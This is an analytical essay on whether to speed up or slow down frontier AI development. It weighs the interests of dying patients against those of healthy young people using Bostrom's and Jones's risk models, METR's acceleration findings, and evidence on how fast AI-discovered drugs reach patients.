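# Whose risk tolerance should govern the pace of advanced AI development

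## The choice over pace, and who gains or loses by it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are among the leading developers. Their systems write software, do mathematics and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Later systems may find cures for diseases that kill millions of people a year. They may also cause a catastrophe, which here means AI killing most or all people or permanently ending human control. Both prospects depend partly on how quickly developers move, so companies, governments and researchers argue about whether to slow down. People who are dying have a different stake in the decision from people who expect to live another fifty years, but the same pace applies to everyone.

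### How fast frontier AI is moving

The most detailed outside look at the speed of progress comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) put the company's rate of improvement on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the baseline was March 2024 to October 2025.

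*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimated speed-up in progress ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 once the calculation includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The claim that progress has sped up seems well supported, but nobody outside the company can say with confidence by how much.

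The cause of the acceleration may matter more than its size. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance to Anthropic's own researchers, and Lorica adds that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, AI development will advance further in a year in 2027 than it did in 2024, and the decision whether to wait a year matters more than it used to.

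The argument over pace is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low, though it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### What it means to slow down or speed up

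From here on, pace means how soon developers reach each new level of AI capability and put it to use. A developer can hold back at either step. It can train its next model later or with less computing power, or it can train the model on schedule and then keep it in the laboratory for months of testing. The best pace may differ between the two steps. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom finds that under many assumptions the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then wait briefly before full deployment.

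People who want to "slow down" AI can want very different things, from a slightly slower pace to a pause, which is a temporary halt. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for enough time to make each model safe and for outside evaluators to confirm it, but says this does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on safety research. The forecaster Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rules out a pause because he says China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI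 race*.

Wanting a slower pace is also different from being able to bring one about. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, calls the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it "capability restraint". A company that would gladly slow down if its rivals did, but won't do so alone, has little of this ability. Some proposals would set a risk ceiling rather than a speed. The ceiling is a fixed upper limit on the probability of catastrophe that a developer may create in a given period, and development could go as fast as it allowed.

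### What a year's delay would mean for two people

Suppose Irene has heart disease that will kill her in about a year, while Sam is 25, healthy, and can expect to live roughly another 50 years. At the current pace, an AI system would arrive in ten months and promptly yield a cure for Irene's disease. A slowdown would delay the cure by a year, to 22 months from now. Irene and Sam both think that the faster course carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that a year of extra safety work would reduce it to 8%.

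Irene has a 90% chance of living to receive the cure on the faster course, but on the slower one she dies about ten months before it exists. For her own lifespan, a catastrophe would be little worse than the delay, because an AI that killed everyone in the tenth month would shorten her life by about two months.

Sam would lose about fifty years of life in the same event, and the delay lowers his chance of that by two percentage points. In exchange, he has to survive one more year before the new medicine arrives. Bostrom puts the yearly death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in developed countries at about 0.05 to 0.08%. Sam therefore accepts less than a tenth of a percentage point of added risk for a reduction of two points, and he would have reason to want the delay even if it made AI only slightly safer.

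Irene and Sam hold exactly the same beliefs about AI but want opposite things, and neither is mistaken. Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, draws the same conclusion about whole populations. Other things equal, he argues, the old and the sick should want superintelligence sooner than people who are already secure and content.

Many people are in Irene's position. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at about 170,000 a day. Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, give 63 million deaths for 2025, or about 172,600 a day. The 2025 figure is a projection, since the underlying series comes from the 2024 edition of the United Nations' population estimates and projections (Our World in Data, *Number of deaths*, 2024).

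The daily figure multiplied by 365 would equal the number of lives lost to a year's delay only if successful AI ended all deaths on the day it arrived. The people who die because of a delay are those who would die between the date a treatment would have reached them and the later date it does. Who they are depends on when the treatments come. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If that is right, Irene dies under either pace, and the losers from a delay are people who will fall ill around 2030 or later, many of whom feel well today. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expects major medical advances within about 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026), though even that might be too late for Irene.

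### Risk estimates, risk tolerance and the authority to decide

The example holds fixed the estimate of how likely catastrophe is, but real people's estimates differ widely. Axios reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

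A decision about pace depends on the difference between the probability of catastrophe on a faster course and the probability on a slower one. Numbers like these cannot settle it, however accurate they are, because each is a single figure for the future as a whole. Someone who thinks the danger is 50% whatever anybody does has less reason to wait than someone who thinks it is 5% and that a year's work would halve it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects on similar grounds to describing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern the technology. He and Lifland both want to go slower, and much of their disagreement is about how much an extra year or two would reduce the risk.

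Risk tolerance is how much chance of a bad outcome a person will accept for a given benefit. It varies with circumstances, as between Irene and Sam, and with temperament. Two healthy 25-year-olds with identical beliefs can disagree about pace if one would risk a lot for a much longer life and the other would not.

It is hard to tell people's estimates of the risk from their tolerance for it by asking what pace they want. An old man who favours a slower pace may be cautious by nature, may think AI far more dangerous than his neighbours do, or may be concerned for his granddaughter's future. Bostrom warns in a footnote that stated preferences need not follow from a person's narrow interests, for these reasons among others. Some people care about generations not yet born, some stand to profit from speed, and some adjust their answers to sound respectable. A poll in which older people favoured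 slower development would therefore not refute the claim that they have more to gain from haste, because other factors also affect their answers.

Authority is the right to make the decision for other people, and neither a good estimate nor a high tolerance for risk gives someone that right. Irene may reasonably accept a 10% chance of death for herself, but it does not follow that she may accept it for Sam. Likewise, the fact that Sam would be better off waiting does not obviously entitle him to take away Irene's last chance. Bostrom's calculations favour fairly early dates, but he grants that they do not by themselves imply any particular policy.

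An exchange at Anthropic shows that people who agree about the danger can still act differently. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Hubinger replied in public that Coxon was right about the danger and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe, but he defended the company as trying its best. Axios quotes no probability from Coxon, so it is unclear whether the two men's estimates match, but both are plainly alarmed. Coxon's complaint is only partly about the odds, since a person can object to someone else gambling with his life even when the bet is a good one.

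Disputes about that kind of objection use three terms. Third-party risk is risk that falls on people other than the one who chooses and benefits. Judging a choice ex ante means looking at each person's prospects beforehand, while judging it ex post means looking at how people actually fare. The faster course is an excellent bet for Irene ex ante, but ex post it has either saved her or killed her along with everyone else.

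On a person-affecting view, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. Bostrom adopts this view in his paper, so he leaves out the future generations who would never be born if there were a catastrophe. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Irene could appeal to it because she has less life left, and Sam could because he has lived less so far.

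### Why drug regulation is a useful comparison

Drug regulators have dealt with a smaller version of this conflict for decades. Approving a drug too early may injure people who would have done better without it, but patients die waiting if approval comes too late. The sickest patients often want a drug approved sooner than a cautious official would approve it. Agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration have asked patients what risks they would accept, and then had to decide how much weight to give their answers.

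Their procedures also separate three things that arguments about AI tend to blur. Clinical trials supply the risk estimate, patients supply the tolerance for risk, and the law gives the agency its authority. Researchers measure that tolerance with patient preference studies, in which they ask patients which benefits, harms and trade-offs are acceptable. One common design is the discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options. A respondent might choose between a treatment that adds two years of life with a 4% chance of a fatal side effect and one that adds one year with a 1% chance. The researchers vary the numbers from question to question and use the choices to estimate how much risk people will accept for a given amount of extra time.

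One result of such a survey is a maximum acceptable risk, the highest probability of a stated harm that a person will accept for a stated benefit. If someone would take the two-year treatment at any fatal risk up to 6% and refuse it above that, their maximum acceptable risk is 6%. The figure would change if the harm or the benefit changed.

Averages of these figures can mislead because they hide preference heterogeneity, the variation in preferences within a population. An average of 6% could come from a group in which everyone would accept 6%, or from one in which half would accept 11% and half only 1%. A rule set at 6% would suit nobody in the second group. A drug regulator can deal with such differences by approving the drug with a clear warning and leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. The comparison is limited mainly because nobody can opt out of the pace of AI, whereas a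 patient can refuse a drug and so avoid a risk that others accept.

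## Why a person near death can accept more risk

The economists Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) worked out part of Irene's reasoning in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, a study of how much a rational person would pay to reduce a risk of dying. They identified a "dead-anyway" effect: people will pay more for the same reduction in risk when they are already likely to die. Money is usually worth less to people after they die, so someone who will probably die gives up little by spending it. A person with a fatal disease may sensibly spend almost everything on a small chance of a cure.

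Suppose a captor makes a man play Russian roulette with a six-chamber revolver but offers to sell him the removal of one bullet. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that a rational player should pay more to go from four bullets to three than from one to none, although people tend to feel the reverse. With three bullets left, he still has an even chance of dying, and his money would do him little good if he died. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, a person with 50 units of wealth would pay 15.7 of them to cut a 25% risk of death to 18.75%. On the same assumptions, someone facing a 75% risk would pay about 25.5 units for an equal cut of 6.25 percentage points.

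The effect is limited because a large payment makes a person poorer, so each further unit of money is harder to give up. Breyer and Felder (2002), in *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed*, add that the explanation assumes people cannot buy annuities or life insurance.

The dead-anyway effect is about money, whereas the choice over AI is between one risk of death and another. In that choice, a person near death can accept more risk because she has fewer years to lose. Irene has about one year left and Sam has about fifty, so a 10% chance of immediate death shortens her expected life by about five weeks and his by five years.

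Pratt and Zeckhauser did not want governments to base spending on the dead-anyway effect. A dying person spends freely because her money has lost most of its value to her, but public money comes from people who still value it. AI raises a similar difficulty because the same risk that takes five weeks off Irene's life expectancy takes five years off Sam's.

### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a yes-or-no choice between launching superintelligence now and never building it. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Let L0 be the years a person can expect to live without it, L1 the years they can expect if it goes well, and x the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Launching gives (1 − x) × L1 expected years, while never launching gives L0. Launching therefore increases life expectancy if

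x < 1 − L0/L1

| Expected years without advanced AI | Expected years if it goes well | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,400 | 97% |
| 40 | 60 | 33% |
| 1 | 20 | 95% |
| 50 | 60 | 17% |

The first two rows are Bostrom's. He gets 40 years by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth, and 1,400 by assuming medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties. The other two rows are closer to Irene and Sam and assume more modest medical progress. The break-even risk depends only on the ratio of the two lifespans, so Irene's is almost as high as that of an average person who would gain 1,360 years, even though she would gain just 19.

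Bostrom also considers that life might get better as well as longer. If each year after a successful launch were worth twice as much as a year today, the break-even risk in the second row would rise from 33% to 67%.

These are life-expectancy thresholds, not recommendations. At a 97% risk, the average person can expect about 40 more years whether or not anyone launches the AI, but most people live out their lives if no one does, and everyone almost certainly dies at once if someone does. A person could accept the arithmetic and still refuse the gamble at a 20% risk, or at 2%.

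The calculation explains why Bostrom rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette. A player can avoid the danger by refusing to pull the trigger, but people who refuse to build superintelligence still die of other causes. He prefers a comparison to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who will probably die within months without the operation but may benefit from waiting a little for a better surgeon.

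The surgery comparison fits Irene very well. Sam is more like a young man with a condition that will not trouble him for decades, who has time to let the surgeons practise first. The comparison also fits poorly with a decision about everyone, because a surgeon normally has the patient's consent and a failed operation does not kill anyone else.

### When waiting is worth it

The real choice is usually between launching now and launching later, when AI may be safer. Take the earlier example, in which a year's delay cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. Suppose that nearly all the value for each person lies in living to see a successful launch, as it would if success brought centuries of life. Launching now gives everyone a 90% chance of that. Waiting gives a 92% chance, but only to those who survive the year. If d is a person's chance of dying during the year, launching now is better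 for them when

0.90 > (1 − d) × 0.92

which means that d must exceed 1 − 0.90/0.92, or about 2.2%. In the United States, men reach a yearly death rate of 2.2% in their late sixties and women in their early seventies, roughly speaking. A seriously ill person can be far above it at any age. On these numbers, Irene and most people over 75 would do better with the faster course, and nearly everyone under 60 in reasonable health would do better to wait.

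Bostrom's Appendix A extends this to delays of any length. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting longer makes a launch more likely to succeed, but it also means that more people die before a launch that would have saved them. The benefit of waiting shrinks as the risk does, and in Bostrom's model it no longer covers the cost once the risk has fallen to

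p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

If the risk is already below p* today, the best course is to launch at once. Bostrom sets m0 at 2.5% a year, or one in 40, and m1 at about 0.07% a year, or one in 1,400. The table gives some of the delays he calculates.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
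| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays occur only when the initial risk is high and safety improves at a moderate rate. If it improves very slowly, people have little reason to wait, and if it improves very quickly, a short wait removes most of the risk.

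The same formula gives Irene and Sam very different thresholds. Suppose safety work removes a fifth of the risk each year, as in the example. With a life expectancy of one year, Irene would want to launch at any risk below about 82%. Sam's yearly death rate is already about as low as the rate Bostrom assumes after a successful launch, so his p* is roughly zero. He would wait until the risk had almost vanished or his own death rate had risen with age. Bostrom worries in a footnote that if healthy people always make the decision, each new generation may put off the launch for the same reason.

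Bostrom's basic model uses a death rate of 2.5% a year for everyone, but real people die mostly in old age. About 63 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.8%, so the model overstates the deaths from a one-year delay about threefold. If the initial risk is 10% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay for the population as a whole is about five weeks at a death rate of 2.5%, but about five years at the actual rate. The overstatement shrinks over longer delays, because the people alive today grow older, but the model is still biased towards haste when the choice is about a delay of a few years.

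### Discounting, and a pause after the capability exists

Some people care less about a year of life the further off it is. Economists model this by discounting, reducing the value of each future year by a fixed percentage for every year until it arrives. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk for the yes-or-no choice then falls from 97% to about 44%.

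Discounting can also make the best delay much longer, but only where safety progress is slow. Bostrom finds that with an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best course from launching at once to waiting 29 years. With an initial risk of 20% and progress of 50% a year, the best delay is 2.6 years with or without discounting. If life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting can instead favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

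Safety research probably does not advance at a constant rate either. Researchers can test and repair a system much better once it exists, and they will tend to solve the easier problems first. In a more elaborate model, Bostrom therefore separates the time before developers reach the capability from any pause before they use it widely. In all his main scenarios, the remaining risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, either 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and 2% a year after that.

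Suppose the capability is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Bostrom finds that an initial risk of 20% would justify a pause of 9.4 months once the capability exists, and that a risk of 50% would justify 1.3 years. If developers could also shorten those five years, the best plan in both cases would be to reach the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly at first and slowing down near the end.

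Many of the best pauses in this model last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years because the assumed rate of safety progress drops at those points. The lengths therefore mostly reflect Bostrom's guesses about safety research, which he supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. The general advice to save some of the waiting until the system is finished is more reliable than these numbers, since it depends only on the assumption that researchers learn more from the finished system than from its predecessors.

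A fixed pause is also worse than one that depends on what developers discover. Bostrom adds a series of imperfect safety tests to the model, where the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. In the five-year scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

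### Why extra years and extra money lose value

Few people with forty years left to live would accept a coin flip that gave them eighty years on heads and killed them on tails. The flip leaves their life expectancy unchanged, so refusing it suggests that they value the second forty years less than the first. Economists describe this with a curvature parameter, γ (gamma). For values of γ below 1, the value of x years is proportional to x^(1−γ). When γ is zero, every added year counts equally, and the higher γ is, the faster further years lose value.

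Bostrom takes his γ of 0.26 from health economics research. Without discounting, this value lowers the break-even risk from 97% to 93% for the person who could live 1,400 years, and from 33% to 26% for the one who could live 60. A person with this γ would turn down the coin flip but would still accept a 40% chance of immediate death for a doubled lifespan. Many people would presumably refuse that too, so 0.26 may be too low for gambles this large.

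Curvature also has only a moderate effect on the best delay. With 3% discounting, life twice as good after launch, and an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 6.7 years if γ is zero and 8.4 years if it is 0.26. Bostrom calculates that launching after 8.4 years would still carry a 20.6% risk of killing everyone.

The parameter γ matters much more when the benefit of AI is money. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) applies γ to annual consumption instead of lifespan. In the paper's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so it makes sense to keep using AI.

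As people grow richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop developing advanced AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In Jones's results, how soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Final consumption compared with today | Total extinction risk accepted |
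|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the yearly risk were 2%, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption from the start, and people should not use the AI at all, whatever their γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration. A small change in the assumed risk can change the recommendation from forty years of growth to an immediate halt.

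His second model has a single risk of extinction at launch and allows AI to lengthen life. If AI only raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% when γ is 2 and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even infinite consumption would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%. But if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise to 29.0% and 26.5%. Most of that increase comes from longer life, since halving the death rate without any extra growth would give limits of about 25%.

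Jones explains that longer life and extinction risk are measured in the same units. More money is of little use to someone who already has plenty, but added years of life replace what a catastrophe would take away. This supports Irene's case for haste only to the extent that AI produces medicine that reaches her in time, because a doubled income would do little for her in her last year. Extra income would greatly improve the life of someone poor but healthy, so Jones's model implies that they should accept more risk than a rich person.

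His γ describes how quickly additional money loses value to a person, while Bostrom's describes how quickly additional years of life do, so their values can differ without conflicting. A person could be very cautious about gambling for wealth and much bolder about gambling for a longer life.

### Testing the premises

These calculations need probabilities that nobody knows. In the example of a year's delay, the break-even death rate was 2.2% because the delay cut the risk from 10% to 8%. If the delay cut the risk only to 9.5%, the break-even rate would be about 0.6%, which Americans reach in their fifties. If it cut the risk to 5%, the rate would be about 5%, which they reach at around 80. The age at which a person does better not to wait can therefore vary by about 25 years, depending on how much a year of safety work reduces the risk.

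The result also depends on the assumption of very long lives. If a successful launch gave everyone 25 more years instead of centuries, the year spent waiting would be a noticeable part of a person's remaining life. The break-even death rate would rise from 2.2% to about 6%, which Americans reach in their early eighties. Irene would still prefer the faster course, but many people in their seventies would not.

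Other medical progress would also make waiting less dangerous. Bostrom grants that if ageing were about to slow by 90%, people would run no more risk of dying during fifty years of safety work than they now do in less than ten years. He mostly treats such progress as a variation on the main model and gives no estimate of how likely it is.

Irene's high break-even risk also assumes that a catastrophe would kill her quickly. If AI ended human control without killing everyone, the survivors might face something worse than death. If Irene considered that outcome as bad as losing 20 good years in addition to her remaining year, her break-even risk for a treatment that gave her 20 years would fall from 95% to about 48%. But Bostrom points out that some people might survive a failed launch, and the break-even risk would be higher if their lives were still worth living.

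Most people care about more than their own survival. Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since old people want more time for their grandchildren and young people want their parents saved. That may be right for relatives alive today, but it leaves out anyone who also cares whether humanity continues. Binder (2021) argues in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, while selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles.

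A little concern for future generations can change the best launch date considerably. In Bostrom's basic model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best course for people alive today is to launch after about 9 years, when the risk is 32% and their life expectancy is 774 years. If they waited about 22 years, they would give up a tenth of that expectancy and halve the risk to 16%. Someone who placed even a modest value on future generations might accept that trade.

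Both Bostrom and Jones also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. An individual who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one to the other. But if a tenth of the population died, the rest could carry on, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do so. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and that accounting for it could lower the acceptable risk.

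Finally, a delay makes AI safer only if people use the time well. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Development might move into secret military programmes or to less careful countries. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance explosively afterwards. If a year's delay raised the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 11%, Sam would have the same reason as Irene to oppose it.

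## Would faster AI help people who are dying now?

Irene's case for faster AI development assumes that an AI system will produce her cure within months and that a slowdown would delay it. If either assumption is wrong, a faster pace does little for her, however much risk she would accept.

### The case for expecting fast cures

Amodei, who worked in biology before he ran an AI company, made the best-known prediction of rapid medical progress. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he argued that AI could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would otherwise achieve in 50 to 100. Those five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, by which he means something like a data centre full of geniuses.

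Amodei thinks that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few people often make these discoveries, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, for about 25 years before anyone realised that it could edit genes. Amodei infers that the main constraint is a shortage of talent, and that enough capable AI researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He imagines AI choosing experiments and directing robots or people to run them, as well as analysing existing data. But he doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others.

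Counting researchers leads to a similar expectation. Tens of thousands of people now do advanced medical research. If hundreds of millions of AI copies could do the same work, a cure that humans would have found in 2200 might arrive within years. But a thousand times as many researchers will not get a thousand times as many results if they are all waiting for the same experiments.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) surveyed outside experts and found that most expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do. The most optimistic quarter of the panel expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 50% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The panel answered before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, so its forecasts may be too cautious.

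### AI-aided medicine in late 2026

As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Many candidates are in human trials, and Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) cites a count of 75 AI-aided drugs and vaccines that had entered them.

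Rentosertib, one of the most advanced AI-designed drugs, treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule. Patients survive for an average of only three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose doctors led the drug's trial.

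*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes that trial, in which 71 patients received one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that the amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on placebo. The result is promising, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and 12 weeks is too short to show whether anyone lived longer. The investigators also found the quality-of-life data largely inconclusive, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*.

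Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the first patient in a phase 3 trial, the large comparison that usually comes before an application for approval. The trial is designed to follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for 52 weeks each, according to a report on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026).

Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib is closer to approval. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected decision date. In a direct comparison, the drug completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients, against 14% for a rival. Zasocitinib is a doubtful example of AI discovery, since its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Psoriasis rarely kills anyone, so approval would not help Irene.

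AI-discovered drugs have a mixed record in clinical trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI Discovered Drugs Clinical Trials 2026* cites a 2024 analysis in which 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, which mainly tests safety. Only about 40% passed phase 2, which tests whether a drug seems to work, close to the historical average. AI may so far have helped chemists design safe molecules more than it has helped anyone understand disease. But researchers designed those drugs with tools that are now several years old, so the figures are weak evidence about what 2026 systems can do.

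### How long a discovery takes to reach a patient

William Blair's *How AI Is and Isn't Rewriting the Life of a Drug* puts the average time from idea to approval at ten years or more, and estimates that about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials are approved. The table compares the usual length of each stage with rentosertib's history. The usual design time comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, the usual trial times from FDA figures, and the dates of rentosertib's earlier trials from an unofficial tracker, *A Watershed Moment for AI Drug Discovery*.

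| Stage | Usual time | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–5 years | About 18 months |
| Phase 1 | Several months | November 2021 to 2023, in two countries |
| Phase 2 | Several months to 2 years | July 2023 to June 2024 |
| Phase 3 | 1–4 years | Began September 2026 |
| Regulator's review | About 6 months for zasocitinib, which has priority | Not yet reached |

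AI saved Insilico between one and a half and three and a half years at the design stage. More than two years passed between the end of the phase 2 trial in China and the first phase 3 patient, longer than it took to design the drug. If recruitment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in late 2028, and approval before 2029 seems unlikely.

Many terminal illnesses kill faster than that. People with pancreatic cancer that has spread typically live for less than a year after diagnosis, and people with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, for a little over a year. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which destroys the nerves that control movement, usually kills within two to five years of the first symptoms. Almost nobody diagnosed today with either cancer would live to receive a drug invented today unless its trials went far faster than rentosertib's.

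Someone newly diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis has a reasonable chance of living until 2029. Rentosertib could help them if it works, but Insilico had designed the drug by 2021, so a slowdown in frontier AI in 2027 would not delay its trial. A slowdown also would not delay most other drugs that could reach people who are dying now, because they are already in trials.

### Whom a one-year speed-up would reach

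Suppose that a faster pace brings a complete cure for some disease one year sooner. Let s be the average number of years that patients survive after diagnosis, and assume that their chance of dying is the same at every moment. If the cure would otherwise arrive T years from now, the share of people diagnosed today whom the speed-up saves is

e^(−(T−1)/s) − e^(−T/s)

These are the people who would still be alive at the earlier date but dead by the later one. The table gives the number saved per 1,000 people diagnosed today.

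| Average survival | Cure in 1 year instead of 2 | Cure in 4 years instead of 5 | Cure in 9 years instead of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 233 | 12 | Fewer than 1 |
| 3.5 years | 187 | 79 | 19 |
| 10 years | 86 | 64 | 39 |

The sickest patients gain the most if the cure is very close and the least if it is further away. For the first column to apply, AI would have to find a cure almost immediately and doctors would have to test it within months. The later columns are closer to Amodei's prediction, and the last is about as long as drug development usually takes.

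A speed-up could still save many lives despite these small numbers. If a disease kills 100,000 people a year, a cure that comes a year sooner saves about 100,000 people, regardless of when it arrives. But if patients survive for an average of one year and the cure arrives in four years instead of five, only about 1,200 of those 100,000 are ill today, and the rest have yet to fall ill.

The calculation also assumes that a year's progress in AI brings the cure forward by a full year. That holds only if AI is the only thing holding up the cure. If hospitals are already testing as many drugs as they can, any additional candidates will have to wait to be tested.

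### Could stronger AI shorten the trials too?

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Her mother developed breast cancer at 45, and Pierson had her ovaries removed a few weeks before she explained, at 35, why she still wants slower AI in *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, 2026). Amodei once mentored her.

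Pierson expects AI to contribute to a cure but doubts that it will find one soon. AI does best in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can generate endless data, experiment freely and measure the results exactly. Cancer researchers have limited data from biological experiments and from trials that cannot run at the speed of a computer, and they cannot ethically experiment on patients at will. She adds that scientists have not yet made full use of existing AI, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

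Amodei accepts that clinical trials are slow but thinks stronger AI would shorten them. He argues that trials take so long mostly because today's drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and doctors need a large study to tell such a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, if a drug's effect is twice as large, a trial needs only a quarter as many patients to detect it. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug could go through the whole process in about a year. Better animal models or computer simulations might also reduce the number of failed attempts.

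This reply is strong for drugs that have large, fast effects. If a treatment made most advanced pancreatic tumours disappear, a small trial would reveal it within months. The reply is weaker for slow diseases and for prevention. The COVID-19 trials finished quickly partly because the virus was infecting so many people, whereas a drug that prevents dementia might take years to show any benefit. Amodei himself notes that ageing happens over decades.

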